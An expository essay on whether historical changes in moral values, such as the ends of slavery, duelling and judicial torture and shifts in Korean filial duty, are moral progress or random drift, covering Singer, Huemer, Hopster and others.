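# Historical value change as moral progress or arbitrary drift

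## What has changed and what would count as progress

Moral attitudes change from one century to the next, sometimes greatly. Philosophers, historians and social scientists disagree about what causes these changes and whether any of them count as progress. The neutral term *value change* means a shift over time in what the members of a society consider right, good or worth caring about, whether or not the shift is an improvement. *Moral progress* is a change in values or conduct that is an improvement by some standard, and anyone who uses the term has to state that standard.

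The best-known changes in values are part of *liberalization*, the long movement of attitudes towards equal status, individual freedom and less violence. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) note in *Moral progress* that two hundred years ago the economy of the United States thrived on slavery, women could not vote, and homosexuality was a crime. Britain's Parliament ended the slave trade in 1807 and passed a law against slavery itself in 1833. The United States abolished slavery in 1865. New Zealand gave women the vote in national elections in 1893, and sex between men in private became legal in England and Wales in 1967.

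Judicial torture, the infliction of pain by courts to extract confessions, ended earlier and less neatly. Louis XVI abolished it in France by declarations of 1780 and 1788. Yet in 1768 Maria Theresa of Austria had issued a criminal code with appendices on how courts should properly apply torture, and that code stayed in force until 1787, according to the University of Oregon's *Judicial Torture in Eighteenth-Century Europe*. Duelling disappeared within a generation. On 21 March 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, met the Earl of Winchelsea for a duel at Battersea Fields (VPM's *An Awkward Encounter* (2010) reprints the scene). Less than three decades later, Goldblatt writes in *The Honour Code* (2010), nobody could have imagined a prime minister duelling with impunity.

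Other changes fit liberalization only loosely or not at all. Christian Europe long condemned lending at interest as usury. England's Parliament allowed interest of up to 10 per cent in 1545, banned it again in 1552 and lifted the ban in 1571, and the practice has since lost nearly all its stigma. Workplace sexism, by contrast, has become stigmatized. The Korea Herald's *Fewer Koreans see supporting parents as child's duty* reports that in 2007 more than 52 per cent of South Korean survey respondents accepted that grown children have a duty to support their parents and 24.3 per cent did not, while in 2025 about one in five accepted it and 47.6 per cent did not. The share of South Koreans who think people should marry fell from 56.8 per cent in 2014 to 48.1 per cent in 2018, then recovered to 55 per cent by 2026, according to The Korea Times' *More Koreans want to marry, but financial hurdles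 remain* (2026). Approval of having children outside marriage rose from 22.4 per cent in 2012 to 38.1 per cent, so opinion became less traditional on that point while support for marriage was recovering.

### Four questions

Discussions of moral progress tend to conflate four questions: whether values changed, whether conduct changed, whether the change was an improvement, and whether it happened because there were good reasons for it. Answering "yes" to any one of them doesn't settle the others.

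Values and conduct often change together, but either can change without the other. As Korean opinion turned against filial support, the share of people aged 65 and over who relied on children or relatives fell by 15.5 percentage points in ten years, to 13.1 per cent in 2024, The Korea Times reported in *More older Koreans cover own living costs as support from children declines* (2026). Murder in Europe, by contrast, has declined sharply since about 1450, and Sauer and colleagues see no sign that changed moral beliefs caused the decline. They cite the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, who credit the growing ability of early modern states to keep the peace. Conversely, many people in Western societies now find factory farming hard to justify, but most still eat its products, according to the entry on *Progress* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

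Whether a change is an improvement depends on what one measures. Younger Koreans have gained individual freedom from the decline of filial duty, but the effect on old people's welfare is less clear. In 2024, 37.7 per cent of Koreans aged 66 and over had incomes below half the median, though the loss of family support may not be the cause. Some philosophers propose a single measure for all such cases, such as total happiness. Peter Singer favours the size of the *moral circle*, the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts for their own sake. Martha Nussbaum instead lists ten capabilities that she thinks governments ought to secure for everyone, including bodily health, practical reason and play. Sauer and colleagues prefer a plural measure of this kind because a single one can lead people to overlook whatever it leaves out.

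A change can also be an improvement by luck, as when a tyrant dies of cancer and a whole country is better off. Buchanan and Powell don't call that moral progress, because they reserve the term for improvements that people bring about by using or improving their moral powers. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) have a similar intuition about progress in general. In their example, an architect who alters a design at random and happens to end up with a better house has not made progress in designing it. The intuition is reasonable, but including the cause in the definition makes it harder to compare explanations. On the wider usage, the tyrant's death and the fall in murder both count as improvements, and how each came about is a separate empirical question.

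A steady trend does not show that reasons are behind it, either. In Bang's *자식이 부모 모실 필요 없다* (2026), a newspaper report whose headline begins "Children need not look after their parents", the welfare scholar Seo Dong-min attributes the trend in the Korean surveys to shrinking families, which now often leave one couple to support two sets of parents while raising children. This cause is also a reason, since what people owe plausibly depends on what they can bear. But the survey figures could be the same if people simply tend to approve of whatever most households around them do. Each family that stopped supporting its elders would then make the next one a little more likely to think support optional, and opinion would move in one direction for decades without anyone having learned anything about what children owe.

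### A test for reason-tracking

A change is *reason-tracking* if it happened because there were good reasons for it, and would have gone differently if the reasons had been different. We can test the second condition by imagining a history as close as possible to the real one, but without the fact that makes the reason a good one, and asking whether the change would still have happened. If it would have, the reason probably didn't cause the change, however often people cited it.

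The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah has studied how duelling ended. The church had long held it immoral, Enlightenment philosophers thought it irrational, and states across Europe had outlawed it, but gentlemen kept fighting. Appiah found the same delay with footbinding in China and with the slave trade. In BN Review's *The Honor Code*, Troy Jollimore quotes him as doubting that people "were bowled over by new moral arguments" in any of these cases. On Appiah's account, duelling had marked off a class of men who could get away with breaking the law. In the 1830s men of lower rank took it up, so it no longer set anyone apart, and it came to seem vulgar and then funny.

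One obvious objection to the duel is that an exchange of shots does not reveal which man was in the right. To apply the test, suppose that it did, and that the wronged party reliably won. If Appiah is right about the part that status played, gentlemen would probably still have given up duelling before long, because shopkeepers would also have been winning duels when they were in the right. Goldblatt puts more weight on shifts in class power and less on honour, but on either account the end of duelling looks like an improvement that did not track the reasons against it.

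The result is not quite secure. Appiah also writes that "it was the increasing vulgarity of the duel that finally made its wickedness perspicuous", which suggests that the duel's loss of status let people feel the force of an objection they had always known. If so, the objection did help end the duel, and without it mockery might have reformed the practice instead. The test can also miss a reason that did persuade people, because when two causes are each enough to produce a change, removing one doesn't alter the outcome. Historians therefore also have to trace who was persuaded, by what, and when.

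Dates alone seldom show whether arguments caused a moral change, as the decline of torture illustrates. In Munich, the share of criminal inquests that involved torture fell from about 44 per cent in 1650 to 16 per cent in 1690. Voltaire did not attack the practice until 1763, so he cannot have started the decline. But critics had argued since the sixteenth century that torture measures a person's ability to withstand pain rather than the truth. The judges of 1690 could have known that argument, and it may have influenced them.

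### The hindsight problem

People in any period tend to see history as leading up to their own time. G. W. F. Hegel described world history as the development of freedom through four stages, ending with the constitutional monarchy of the Prussia he lived in. Contemporary philosophers are more careful but face the same difficulty. Dale Jamieson starts from cases that any measure of progress should recognise, including the abolition of slavery and respect for animals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he concedes that his choice of cases may reflect the liberal culture of his own day.

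Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, put the problem in its general form in *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008): anyone who measures progress by the difference from present values will see progress even in a random walk, a path on which every step is a matter of chance. A little arithmetic bears him out. Represent a society's values as a point with *k* coordinates, one for each moral issue, and let each coordinate take an independent random step every year, with mean zero and variance σ². For an observer in year *T*, the expected squared distance to the values of an earlier year *t* is

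*kσ²(T − t)*.

If *kσ²* is 1, the values of 300 years ago lie at an expected squared distance of 300 from the observer's own, those of a century ago at 100, and those of ten years ago at 10. Looking back, the observer sees values move steadily toward his own over three centuries. An observer in any other year would see the same pattern, even one whose opinions the first observer would find repellent.

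The random walk is a simple relative of *neutral drift*, in which a belief becomes more or less common only through chance in who copies whom. Statisticians use neutral drift as a null model, which describes what the record should look like if nothing else is going on. A random walk and real moral improvement both predict that older values will look worse than recent ones to people in the present, so this appearance is weak evidence for either. Long runs of change in one direction would be better evidence against a random walk, which keeps doubling back, but even a proven direction would leave open whether the change was good.

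Yudkowsky considers the obvious reply that people do not believe their own morality is the best possible. He is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees, and can easily imagine a later civilization that counts them as persons and condemns his own for failing to freeze and preserve those that died in human custody. He grants that this proves little, since being able to imagine wiser successors does not show that past changes were improvements. Holden Karnofsky answers the charge of circularity differently. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, he defines moral progress as the changes a reader would endorse as improvements, whether because they come closer to an objective truth or because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, rather than as whatever changes happen to come next. He expects most people to count the growing acceptance of homosexuality as such an improvement.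 This definition avoids the circularity, since a later view need not be a better one. However, it does not explain what produced the change, and a process that produced one welcome result by accident may not produce another.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes three changes that people tend to confuse when they talk about moral progress or decline. Other people's values may move towards ours. The world may move towards what we prefer, as when fewer people live in slavery. Later values may also move away from ours, which he calls moral degeneration. He expects all three at once. In the random-walk model, the third is as certain as the first, because the expected distance from the values of year *T* shrinks until *T* and grows afterwards. An observer in year *T* who counts the approach as progress must therefore believe that decline begins that year. One can object that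 values that merely wander change without getting better or worse, and Armstrong's "degeneration" does mean only distance from a chosen starting point.

Armstrong thinks some changes have a stronger claim to be progress. He argues that almost anyone in history would have agreed that a slave who would be better off free ought to be free if society lost nothing by it, so defenders of slavery had to make false claims about the slaves' own good or appeal to the gains to other people. If he is right, the end of slavery was an improvement by a standard that earlier generations already held, and the verdict depends less on hindsight. The weak point is the condition that society loses nothing, because slaveholders did stand to lose, and how much their loss should count was a large part of the dispute. Armstrong finds no comparable standard for honour or the claims of extended family, and thinks values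 there have changed without direction. Duelling and Korean filial duty would both belong in this second group.

*AI successors* are AI systems that come to hold most of the influence over the future that humans now hold, and their values may differ from those of the people who built them. The economist Robin Hanson has pressed the comparison with human descendants, whose values will also differ from ours. If human values have always changed without good reason, AI successors with different values may look like another such change, and someone who accepts that their great-grandchildren will have strange values has less ground for objecting to machines that do. If past changes happened for good reasons, the comparison is much weaker, because it would hold only for AI systems whose values also responded to good reasons.

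## The expanding-circle account of moral progress

The image of an expanding moral circle comes from the historian W. E. H. Lecky. In *History of European Morals* (1869), he wrote that people's benevolence at first reaches only their family, then extends to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all of humanity and finally animals. Peter Singer quoted Lecky's sentence as the epigraph to *The Expanding Circle* (1981) and tried to explain the pattern. He argues that people who have to justify how they treat others will, over time, include more beings in their concern, because they cannot defend their reasons for excluding them. If he is right, much of liberalization came from people responding to good reasons.

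### Singer's argument

Singer starts with natural selection, which favoured animals that helped their relatives and, in some intelligent species, animals that returned favours. Early humans would therefore have helped close kin more than distant kin, and been grateful to helpers and hostile to cheats. None of these tendencies requires concern for strangers. The primatologist Frans de Waal saw something like this hostility to cheats in chimpanzees. One named Puist helped another, Luit, to fight off an attacker. When the same attacker later turned on Puist, Luit did nothing, and Puist furiously attacked Luit as soon as the fight was over.

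Language let people ask one another for reasons. Singer imagines a woman who takes nuts gathered by another member of her tribe but lets nobody take her own. The others ask why the two cases differ, and "because it benefits me" will not satisfy them. Someone in her position might claim a larger share for being a good warrior. That reason would entitle every equally good warrior to the same share, and she would lose hers if her skill declined. Even if she chose the reason only because it suits her, the others can now hold her to it.

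For a long time people argued mainly about how to apply the customs of their tribe. Singer thinks that contact with other peoples helped them question the customs themselves. Herodotus says that King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks how much money they would want to eat their dead fathers, and then asked some Indians, who did eat theirs, how much they would want to burn them. Both groups refused in horror. Someone who hears this story may conclude that everyone should follow the customs of their own country, or may ask, as Socrates did, whether any custom has a good reason behind it. Singer thinks chance determines when such a questioner appears and whether people listen, but not the long-run direction, because each answer raises a further question.

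Singer then extends the argument beyond the speaker's own society. A Greek tombstone of the fifth century BC honours a man named Pythion for killing seven men, then praises him for "having brought sorrow to no one among all men who dwell on earth", so enemies evidently did not count. Singer argues that anyone who rejects "it benefits me" as a justification within the group cannot consistently offer "it benefits my society" to other groups, because both justifications rest only on the beneficiary's relation to the speaker.

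Singer extends the same reasoning to other species, but only to beings that can feel pleasure or pain. When he imagines being a tree or a mountain, he finds nothing to take into account, so counting their interests would lead to the same decisions as ignoring them. He compares the process to an escalator. The people who first counted by cutting notches in a stick did not foresee square roots, but square roots followed from the counting they began. He admits that his account of the early stages is speculative, because no records survive from that time.

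### Consistency reasoning

The part of this argument that people can use in an actual dispute is *consistency reasoning*: changing a moral judgement because it conflicts with one's judgement of a case that differs in no relevant way. One of Singer's historical examples shows how it works. Under an old French law, when a German who owned property in France died, the state confiscated it. A critic of the law could argue as follows:

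1. You grant that a French owner's property should pass to his heirs.
2. The German owner differs only in nationality.
3. Nationality is irrelevant to whether a person's heirs should inherit.
4. So the German's property should pass to his heirs too.

A defender of the law can respond in several ways. He can withdraw his concession about the French owner and let the state take everyone's property at death, since consistency requires only that the two owners be treated alike. He can deny that nationality is the only difference between the owners, perhaps because foreign heirs would take the wealth abroad. Or he can insist that nationality matters as long as German states confiscate the property of Frenchmen.

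This last position, reciprocity, became French law for a time. The National Assembly abolished the confiscation in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Napoleonic Code later limited the exemption to foreigners whose countries gave the French equal rights, and France removed that limit in 1819. Singer takes the sequence as a case of reasoning overcoming group loyalty. It fits his account, but a government that wanted foreigners to buy land would also have had a motive to drop the limit, and we cannot determine from the dates which motive prevailed.

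Disputes about the facts can block consistency reasoning for generations. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, point out that discrimination creates evidence in its own favour. If a society denies women or black people an education and confines them to menial work, they have little chance to show what they can do, and everyday experience seems to confirm that they are less rational. A slaveholder could accept that colour was irrelevant and still reject the conclusion, because he believed his slaves differed from him in much more than colour.

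Inequality can also weaken the sympathy that leads people to look for inconsistencies. Buchanan and Powell retell a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, from an affectionate grandmother in pre-revolutionary France. She reports with approval that the authorities punished her neighbours for a tax protest, breaking its leader on the wheel and hanging thirteen others. If inequality has these effects, it may have to decrease before arguments for equality can persuade many people.

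### Why the circle grew when it did

Singer's account has a problem with timing. He notes that Confucius, Rabbi Hillel, Jesus and the Stoics all taught some form of impartial concern for others, yet slavery remained legal in much of the world until the nineteenth century. If the argument was available for some two thousand years, something other than the argument has to explain why people began to act on it when they did.

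Part of Singer's answer comes from the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who studied American race relations in *An American Dilemma* (1944). Myrdal found that public discussion kept forcing white Americans to defend local prejudices against general principles they also professed. Education and mobility made the conflict harder to avoid. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker broadens the explanation by adopting Singer's escalator and adding three developments that strengthened it. Literacy let people see the world from the position of strangers, and he thinks the growth of reading helped set off the humanitarian reforms of the eighteenth century. Trade gave people an interest in keeping strangers alive. Abstract reasoning also improved. Average scores on intelligence tests rose through the twentieth century, with large gains on abstract problems, and Pinker suggests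 that people used to thinking in hypotheticals find it easier to view their own group from outside.

Only some of this supports the claim that people's values changed in response to good reasons. Trade protects strangers who have something to sell, and would do so even if there were no good argument for respecting them. Literacy spreads bad arguments as well as good ones, and Germany was one of the most literate countries when the Nazis took power. Improved abstract reasoning comes closest to what Singer describes, but the measured gains came too late to explain the abolition of judicial torture or slavery. At most, they help explain the changes of the past hundred years.

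Edward Westermarck, a philosopher and anthropologist of the early twentieth century, thought that people's sympathies widened without any need for reasoning, because their communities grew from the village to the nation and then towards the whole world. Singer accepts that this happened but thinks reasoning also contributed. The two explanations differ most over beings that cannot return a favour. Singer points to Britain, where more than a million people a year gave blood without pay to strangers they would never meet. When the sociologist Richard Titmuss asked thousands of donors why they had first given, fewer than 2 per cent offered a self-interested reason. Concern for animals is a clearer case, since animals never joined the growing community as partners. Both cases show that people's concern is not limited to those who can repay them, but they do not show that arguments widened it,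 because a person can pity a suffering animal without reasoning about it.

Experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt give some support to this doubt. He told people about an adult brother and sister who had sex once, in secret, with contraception and no ill effects. Most people condemned it, gave reasons that did not fit the story, and kept their verdict when they ran out of reasons. Haidt concludes that moral reasoning more often rationalizes a judgment than causes it. The psychologist Paul Bloom gives reasoning more credit. He notes that babies as young as three months prefer faces of the race most familiar to them, yet many adults support laws against acting on racial prejudice. Bloom thinks that overcoming such an early preference must involve reasoning. But social pressure might achieve the same result in people who have never thought the matter through.

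### Measuring the moral circle

Psychologists have begun to measure how wide people's moral circles are. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), describes the Moral Expansiveness Scale, a questionnaire developed by Crimston and colleagues. Respondents place various beings in an inner circle with family and friends, in an outer circle, at the fringes of moral concern or outside it. Scores vary considerably between people. Waytz and colleagues found in 2019 that conservatives, on average, draw a tighter circle and give more weight to their own group than to humanity or to all sentient beings. Work by Graham and colleagues suggests that attachment to family and group loyalty narrow the circle, while a sense of impartial justice and a dislike of prejudice widen it.

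The circle is a rough model of how people distribute their concern. Some writers draw it as rings ordered by genetic relatedness, but Sauer objects that many people care more about their pets than their grandparents. People also often feel compassion for a single vivid victim rather than for everyone in a ring.

These studies compare people with one another and do not follow a population over time, so they cannot show that the average moral circle has grown. The gap between liberals and conservatives today cannot replace a comparison between centuries. Researchers could give the same questionnaire to successive generations, but the record would begin only in the 2010s. Evidence for earlier periods comes from laws, practices and writings, and the result depends heavily on which examples researchers choose.

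### Beings that have left the circle

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that believers in an expanding circle choose their examples in a badly biased way, counting every addition and defining the losses away. His main example of a loss is the gods. Greek cities consulted oracles on affairs of state, and Herodotus tells of a messenger who met the god Pan on the road and passed on his complaint that the city neglected him, after which the city acted to put this right. The dead have also lost standing. Greek and Roman families kept land partly because their ancestors were buried in it, whereas modern law restricts what the dead can do with their estates, and people have dug up Egyptian mummies to burn as fuel or grind into paint. Gwern adds that some practices have come and gone more than once. Parts of northern Europe used little torture before Roman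 rule and little after it, until the revival of Roman law brought torture back.

Gwern himself quotes a remark by C. S. Lewis that supplies a reply. Lewis argued that people who stop executing witches because they no longer believe in them have not become more humane, just as a man is not humane for putting away his mousetraps when he thinks the mice have gone. Similarly, people who stop sacrificing to Zeus because they think he does not exist have not narrowed their concern. But if a change of factual belief does not count as a narrowing, it should not count as an expansion either, and some of the best-known expansions were then smaller than they seem. Many white people, for example, changed their minds about slavery or segregation partly because they gave up false beliefs about what black people were capable of.

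Lewis's distinction does not help with the dead, since everyone agrees that they existed and had wishes. Singer can exclude them because nothing we do now can matter to them, but a Roman would have rejected that test. The record looks like steady expansion only to someone who already accepts it. Prisoners raise a different difficulty, because they can certainly suffer. Gwern cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people were victims of sexual abuse in American detention in 2008. That is a serious failure of concern, but earlier societies whipped and mutilated offenders, so it is better evidence that the expansion is incomplete than that it has reversed. The evidence still supports a fairly modest historical claim, that over the last few centuries many societies have extended legal protection to more living people, and some have extended a little of it to animals.

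### Progress by dropping rules

Another objection is that the circle has grown, but its growth does not account for most moral progress. The philosopher Michael Huemer, who thinks that moral progress comes from discovering moral truths, points out that the end of duelling, foot-binding and the taboo on premarital sex did not bring any new beings into the circle. Sauer agrees, and Buchanan and Powell's list of ten types of moral progress includes dropping unjustified moral rules, which they call "proper demoralization". Examples would be the loss of the stigma against lending at interest and against life insurance, which people once condemned for putting a price on human life.

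Such rules can last long after they stop doing any good. Some survive because they benefit a powerful minority, and others because nobody wants to be the first to break them, even when most people privately want them gone. Yet a rule that looks useless may still protect someone. Buchanan and Powell concede that a norm against unmarried women having children might be worth keeping in an unjust society that gives poor mothers little support. Whether South Korea's growing approval of such births is an improvement may therefore depend on what help the mothers receive.

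Sauer also doubts that a larger circle is always better. Many people think it is a mistake to treat corporations as persons, and few regret that Germany abolished the privileges of its nobility in 1919. He suggests that even the standard examples of expansion may be by-products of dropping rules, as when people stop treating the tribe's boundary as morally important, which benefits foreigners.

Singer has a good answer to part of this objection. In his theory, a conventional rule should be followed only if doing so serves the interests of everyone affected, counted equally. A ban on sex between men frustrates some people's interests and protects nobody's, so the reasoning that supports widening the circle also supports removing the ban. The objection is therefore stronger against Lecky's image than against Singer's theory. But Singer's answer works only if interests are all that matters in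 ethics, and he has withdrawn his argument for that claim.

### Which differences are relevant

In 1981 Singer made an argument, which he later withdrew, about moral rules that do not rest on anyone's interests. Such a rule either expresses a preference, which we should weigh equally with everyone else's preferences, or reports a moral truth that exists independently of us. Singer found independent moral truths too mysterious to believe in, so only the weighing of preferences was left. In a 2011 afterword he conceded that rejecting these truths undermines his own position. If no moral claim is true, then it is not true that my interests matter no more than yours, and nothing follows about whose preferences we ought to satisfy.

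He also conceded that impartiality allows much more than he had thought. A person may believe that it is always wrong to push a stranger to his death, however many lives that would save, and may apply the rule even when he is among those who die as a result. Such a person is impartial and consistent, yet rejects the policy of satisfying as many preferences as possible.

Singer allows that special obligations to one's family are compatible with impartiality, provided that other people's obligations to their families count just as much. A nationalist can make the same argument about countries. She can hold that all citizens should put their compatriots first without claiming that her own country matters more than others. Appealing to consistency is not enough to refute this view. A critic has to show either that a world where everyone followed it would go badly for its inhabitants, or that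 nationality is the wrong kind of reason for favouring anyone.

Consistency reasoning is therefore most effective when people already agree about which differences matter but have the facts wrong or have not applied their own standard. It could work on the slaveholders Stuart Armstrong describes, who had to make false claims about what was good for their slaves. It is much less effective against someone who sincerely thinks that species or nationality matters in itself. By 2011 Singer had become more willing to believe in objective moral truths that could settle such disagreements. He drew on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that reason can grasp a few moral axioms much as it grasps those of mathematics. One of Sidgwick's axioms is that each person is bound to regard anyone else's good as much as their own.

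## Moral progress as the discovery of moral truth

Michael Huemer thinks history is evidence for the objective moral truths that Singer came to take seriously. Huemer defends *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that societies have become more liberal because liberal values are correct and people have slowly recognised this.

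### Huemer's argument

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, which accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. The evidence here is the spread of liberalism, by which Huemer means a broad outlook that treats persons as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. He finds that attitudes have moved towards this outlook on war, murder, torture, execution, slavery, racial segregation, votes for women, democracy and colonial rule. He writes that no country was a genuine democracy by modern standards in 1800, and that about half of all countries have since become one.

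Huemer also points to Britain's loss of India. Indian campaigners relied on non-violent protest, and Huemer remarks that Genghis Khan would have executed someone like Gandhi. He infers that Britain gave up its empire out of conscience, not because it was too weak to keep it. But Britain was deeply in debt after the Second World War, so conscience may not have been the only reason.

Huemer overstates the trend when he says that it is thousands of years old and that he finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way. Torture returned in parts of northern Europe, and European states built the Atlantic slave system after slavery had largely died out in north-western Europe. The trend of the last two or three centuries is better supported, and his argument requires little more than that.

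He then rejects the rival explanations, beginning with evolution. If liberal attitudes had helped people leave more descendants, they should have spread long before recorded history. If they didn't help, natural selection can't explain why they spread at all. Even if they began to help only recently, genes change far too slowly to explain shifts as fast as the end of legal segregation in the United States in the 1960s.

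Perhaps the same genes produce illiberal attitudes in poor societies and liberal ones in rich societies. Huemer objects that people lived in poor societies for almost all of their history, so natural selection could not have adapted them to rich ones. He adds that the wealthy aristocrats of the past were not liberal. Robin Hanson, in *Testing Moral Progress*, replies that values might change with a society's wealth even if the change is not an adaptation. He also notes that wealth can affect societies differently from individuals. For example, rich people save more than their poorer neighbours, but rich societies do not save more than poor ones.

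People today condemn slavery because they learn from their culture that it is wrong, but Huemer asks why the culture changed. Historians can give local causes. Abraham Lincoln freed most American slaves partly to win a war, and industrial economies may have had less use for slave labour. But slavery became illegal in every country, and over roughly the same period women gained the vote, democracy spread and courts stopped using torture. Huemer argues that if each change had a separate cause, their timing would be a huge coincidence. He also rules out a random walk, because the changes fit a single outlook, have moved in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society.

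The hindsight problem makes the fit with a single outlook weaker evidence than it seems. Huemer replies that liberalism is coherent regardless of who holds it. He contrasts it with an invented creed, "schliberalism", on which fetuses have rights, pleasure is good and people may break promises. As Huemer says, coherence makes liberalism a reasonable candidate for the moral truth. But an aristocratic outlook, in which each rank has its own duties and privileges, is also coherent, so liberalism is not the only candidate.

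### How moral truth would spread

Most philosophers doubt that wrongness can push anything around in the physical world, and Huemer doesn't claim that it can. He thinks we can explain an event by showing that it was to be expected, even if the fact we cite did not cause it. His explanation of abolition runs as follows:

1. Human moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
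3. So people would probably come, in time, to regard slavery as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they generally regard as seriously unjust.
5. So people would probably abolish slavery in time.

Nearly all of Huemer's argument depends on its first step. He assumes that people can know some things *a priori*, meaning without relying on observation, as in mathematics, and that this capacity also works in ethics. On his view, an act can therefore seem wrong to someone on reflection because it is wrong. Emotion, desire and upbringing interfere with this capacity, more in some people than in others. In each generation a few people notice some of their society's errors, but even they find it hard to move far from what everyone around them believes.

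Huemer uses the example of John Locke, who argued in his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) against persecuting people for their religion but refused to extend toleration to atheists because he thought that promises and oaths could not bind them. Once toleration among believers had become ordinary, reformers found it easier to include atheists. Huemer thinks a series of such small corrections can take a society from terrible values to fairly decent ones in a few centuries, although no single person foresees them all.

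Huemer gives two reasons why other people follow the reformers. Only unusually rational people see through the errors of their time, so reformers tend to argue better than their opponents. They are also more likely to be writers, professors or political leaders, whose opinions reach more people than a steelworker's. However, clever and influential people also spread mistakes. Huemer himself quotes Aristotle, who saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves. The mechanism works only if the mistakes of influential people vary enough to roughly cancel out, while their insights push opinion in the same direction. Huemer uses his comparison with other fields of inquiry to make this believable.

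Early societies disagreed about the natural world as much as they did about morals. The Iroquois held that a muskrat made the continents by piling mud on a turtle's back. Today astronomers in Japan, Egypt, France and Venezuela agree that the Earth formed from a cloud of gas and dust. Most people have never examined the evidence for the Earth's age and rely on what their culture teaches, but Huemer says they still know how old the Earth is, because their culture arrived at the answer by a reliable method. He thinks people can know in the same way that slavery is wrong.

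The comparison with scientific discovery is only as strong as the method for checking moral claims. Geologists can explain how they date rocks, and sceptics can repeat the measurements, but someone who doubts a moral intuition can do little except consult more intuitions. Huemer replies that numbers, like moral facts, don't cause anything, yet mathematicians know a great deal about them. But mathematicians have proofs that others can check, and nobody has a comparable way to establish that persons are moral equals. Philosophers such as Sharon Street raise a related worry, that the causes of our moral beliefs have nothing to do with whether those beliefs are true.

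### Explaining the trend without moral truth

The philosopher Jeroen Hopster accepts that values have moved in a liberal direction, though less regularly than Huemer claims. He denies that we need moral truths independent of our minds to explain this. He argues that the changes influenced one another and had common causes, so their shared direction is less of a coincidence than Huemer thinks.

Societies copied each other, and so did movements within them. The American Revolution set an example for the French one, and American campaigners for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights. States negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 together, so their agreement is not a series of separate discoveries. Hopster concedes that such influence explains why so many societies moved in the same direction, but does not explain why they moved in that direction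 rather than another. Huemer can accept this, because the reformers in his account also need other people to copy them.

Technological and economic convergence is a more serious rival explanation. Industry, schooling, better health and fast communication reached many countries over the same few generations, and they could have shifted attitudes on several issues at once. If they would have made people more liberal whether or not liberalism is true, the trend is no evidence for Huemer's theory. A realist could reply that prosperity freed people from fear and so improved their judgement. This may be right, but the realist would have to show that prosperity did improve their judgement and didn't merely change their opinions.

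Hopster also mentions lessons of history, above all the experience of Nazi rule, which strengthened support for liberal values after 1945. A realist can accept the word "lesson". Europeans learned, or relearned, how much suffering a violent and racist state can cause, and this factual discovery changed their values because they already cared about suffering. A realist will say that they were right to care, while Hopster can simply note that they cared.

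The consistency reasoning that Singer relies on is also compatible with realism. Huemer points out that someone who extends concern from the tribe to outsiders must first accept that membership of the tribe is morally irrelevant, and he thinks this premise comes from intuition rather than logic. Hopster replies that people dislike inconsistency and revise their views to escape it, but he grants that they can also escape it by excluding more people. Consistency thus explains why moral views keep changing better than it explains the direction of change.

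To explain the direction of moral change, Hopster relies partly on the view that moral norms solve problems of cooperation. Societies facing similar problems should arrive at similar norms, and a global economy brings together strangers who have to get along. This explanation competes with Huemer's, since people would adopt liberal norms because they work. But empires and slave plantations also organised cooperation among strangers, and the Atlantic slave trade grew along with world commerce. Anyone who explains liberalization by its usefulness must also explain why coercion stopped working.

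None of the five explanations rules out realism, but together they weaken Huemer's evidence for it. Suppose, for illustration, that a liberal trend was 80 per cent likely if liberal moral truths exist and people can recognise them, and 60 per cent likely otherwise. Someone who initially thought realism 50 per cent likely should then raise that to about 57 per cent. Huemer needs the second figure to be much lower than 60 per cent, but the more of the trend Hopster's causes can explain, the higher that figure is.

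Hopster goes further and claims that his explanation is better. It is simpler because it leaves out moral truths, and he thinks it more naturally explains reversals such as Nazi Germany, about which a realist can say little more than that bias took over. He also argues that if reformers resembled scientists, history should show small groups of experts defending moral claims that others had missed, but the people who changed attitudes were more often groups demanding their due. *The dynamics of moral progress* likewise attributes progress mainly to changes in social and economic conditions and in what people are in a position to know.

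The contrast between experts and groups demanding their due is a little too sharp, because an enslaved or disenfranchised person may see an injustice that comfortable people miss, and Huemer could count that as insight. But the evidence about moral reasoning is a problem for both sides. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024), Rehren and Blunden examine the arguments that large numbers of people reason their way to better moral beliefs, and conclude that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. If they are right, Hopster's appeal to consistency is no better supported than Huemer's appeal to reformers who win debates.

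### Moral facts that have effects

A historian can easily leave Huemer's moral facts out of an account of value change, because they cause nothing. Other realists identify moral facts with ordinary facts about people, which do have effects. One is Andres Luco, whose theory Arvan (2021) discusses in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*. Luco holds that moral thinking evolved because it helped people cooperate, and that it consists in judging what would impartially promote the well-being of everyone who interacts, however many they are. He believes such thinking favours emancipation.

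On a view like Luco's, slavery is wrong because it damages people's well-being, and that damage can drive slaves to revolt and lead witnesses to object. This makes the test for reason-tracking easy to apply. If slavery had done its victims no harm, there would have been fewer revolts and less testimony for campaigners to publish, so abolition would probably have been less likely. The test is harder to apply to Huemer's theory. If slavery is wrong as necessarily as seven is prime, it is wrong in every possible history, and we can only imagine removing the facts about suffering that make it wrong.

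Marcus Arvan asks why anyone *ought* to do what moral thinking evolved to do. In his view, Luco can either add a moral fact that does not reduce to natural ones, which returns him to Huemer's position, or say that promoting well-being serves people's own ends. Arvan prefers the second answer and defends a realism of "enlightened self-interest", on which moral truths are truths about how people can best achieve their own ends, including any concern for others. Such truths depend on what people want, so they don't fit the definition of realism given above. Arvan uses a wider definition that requires only that moral claims report facts and are sometimes correct.

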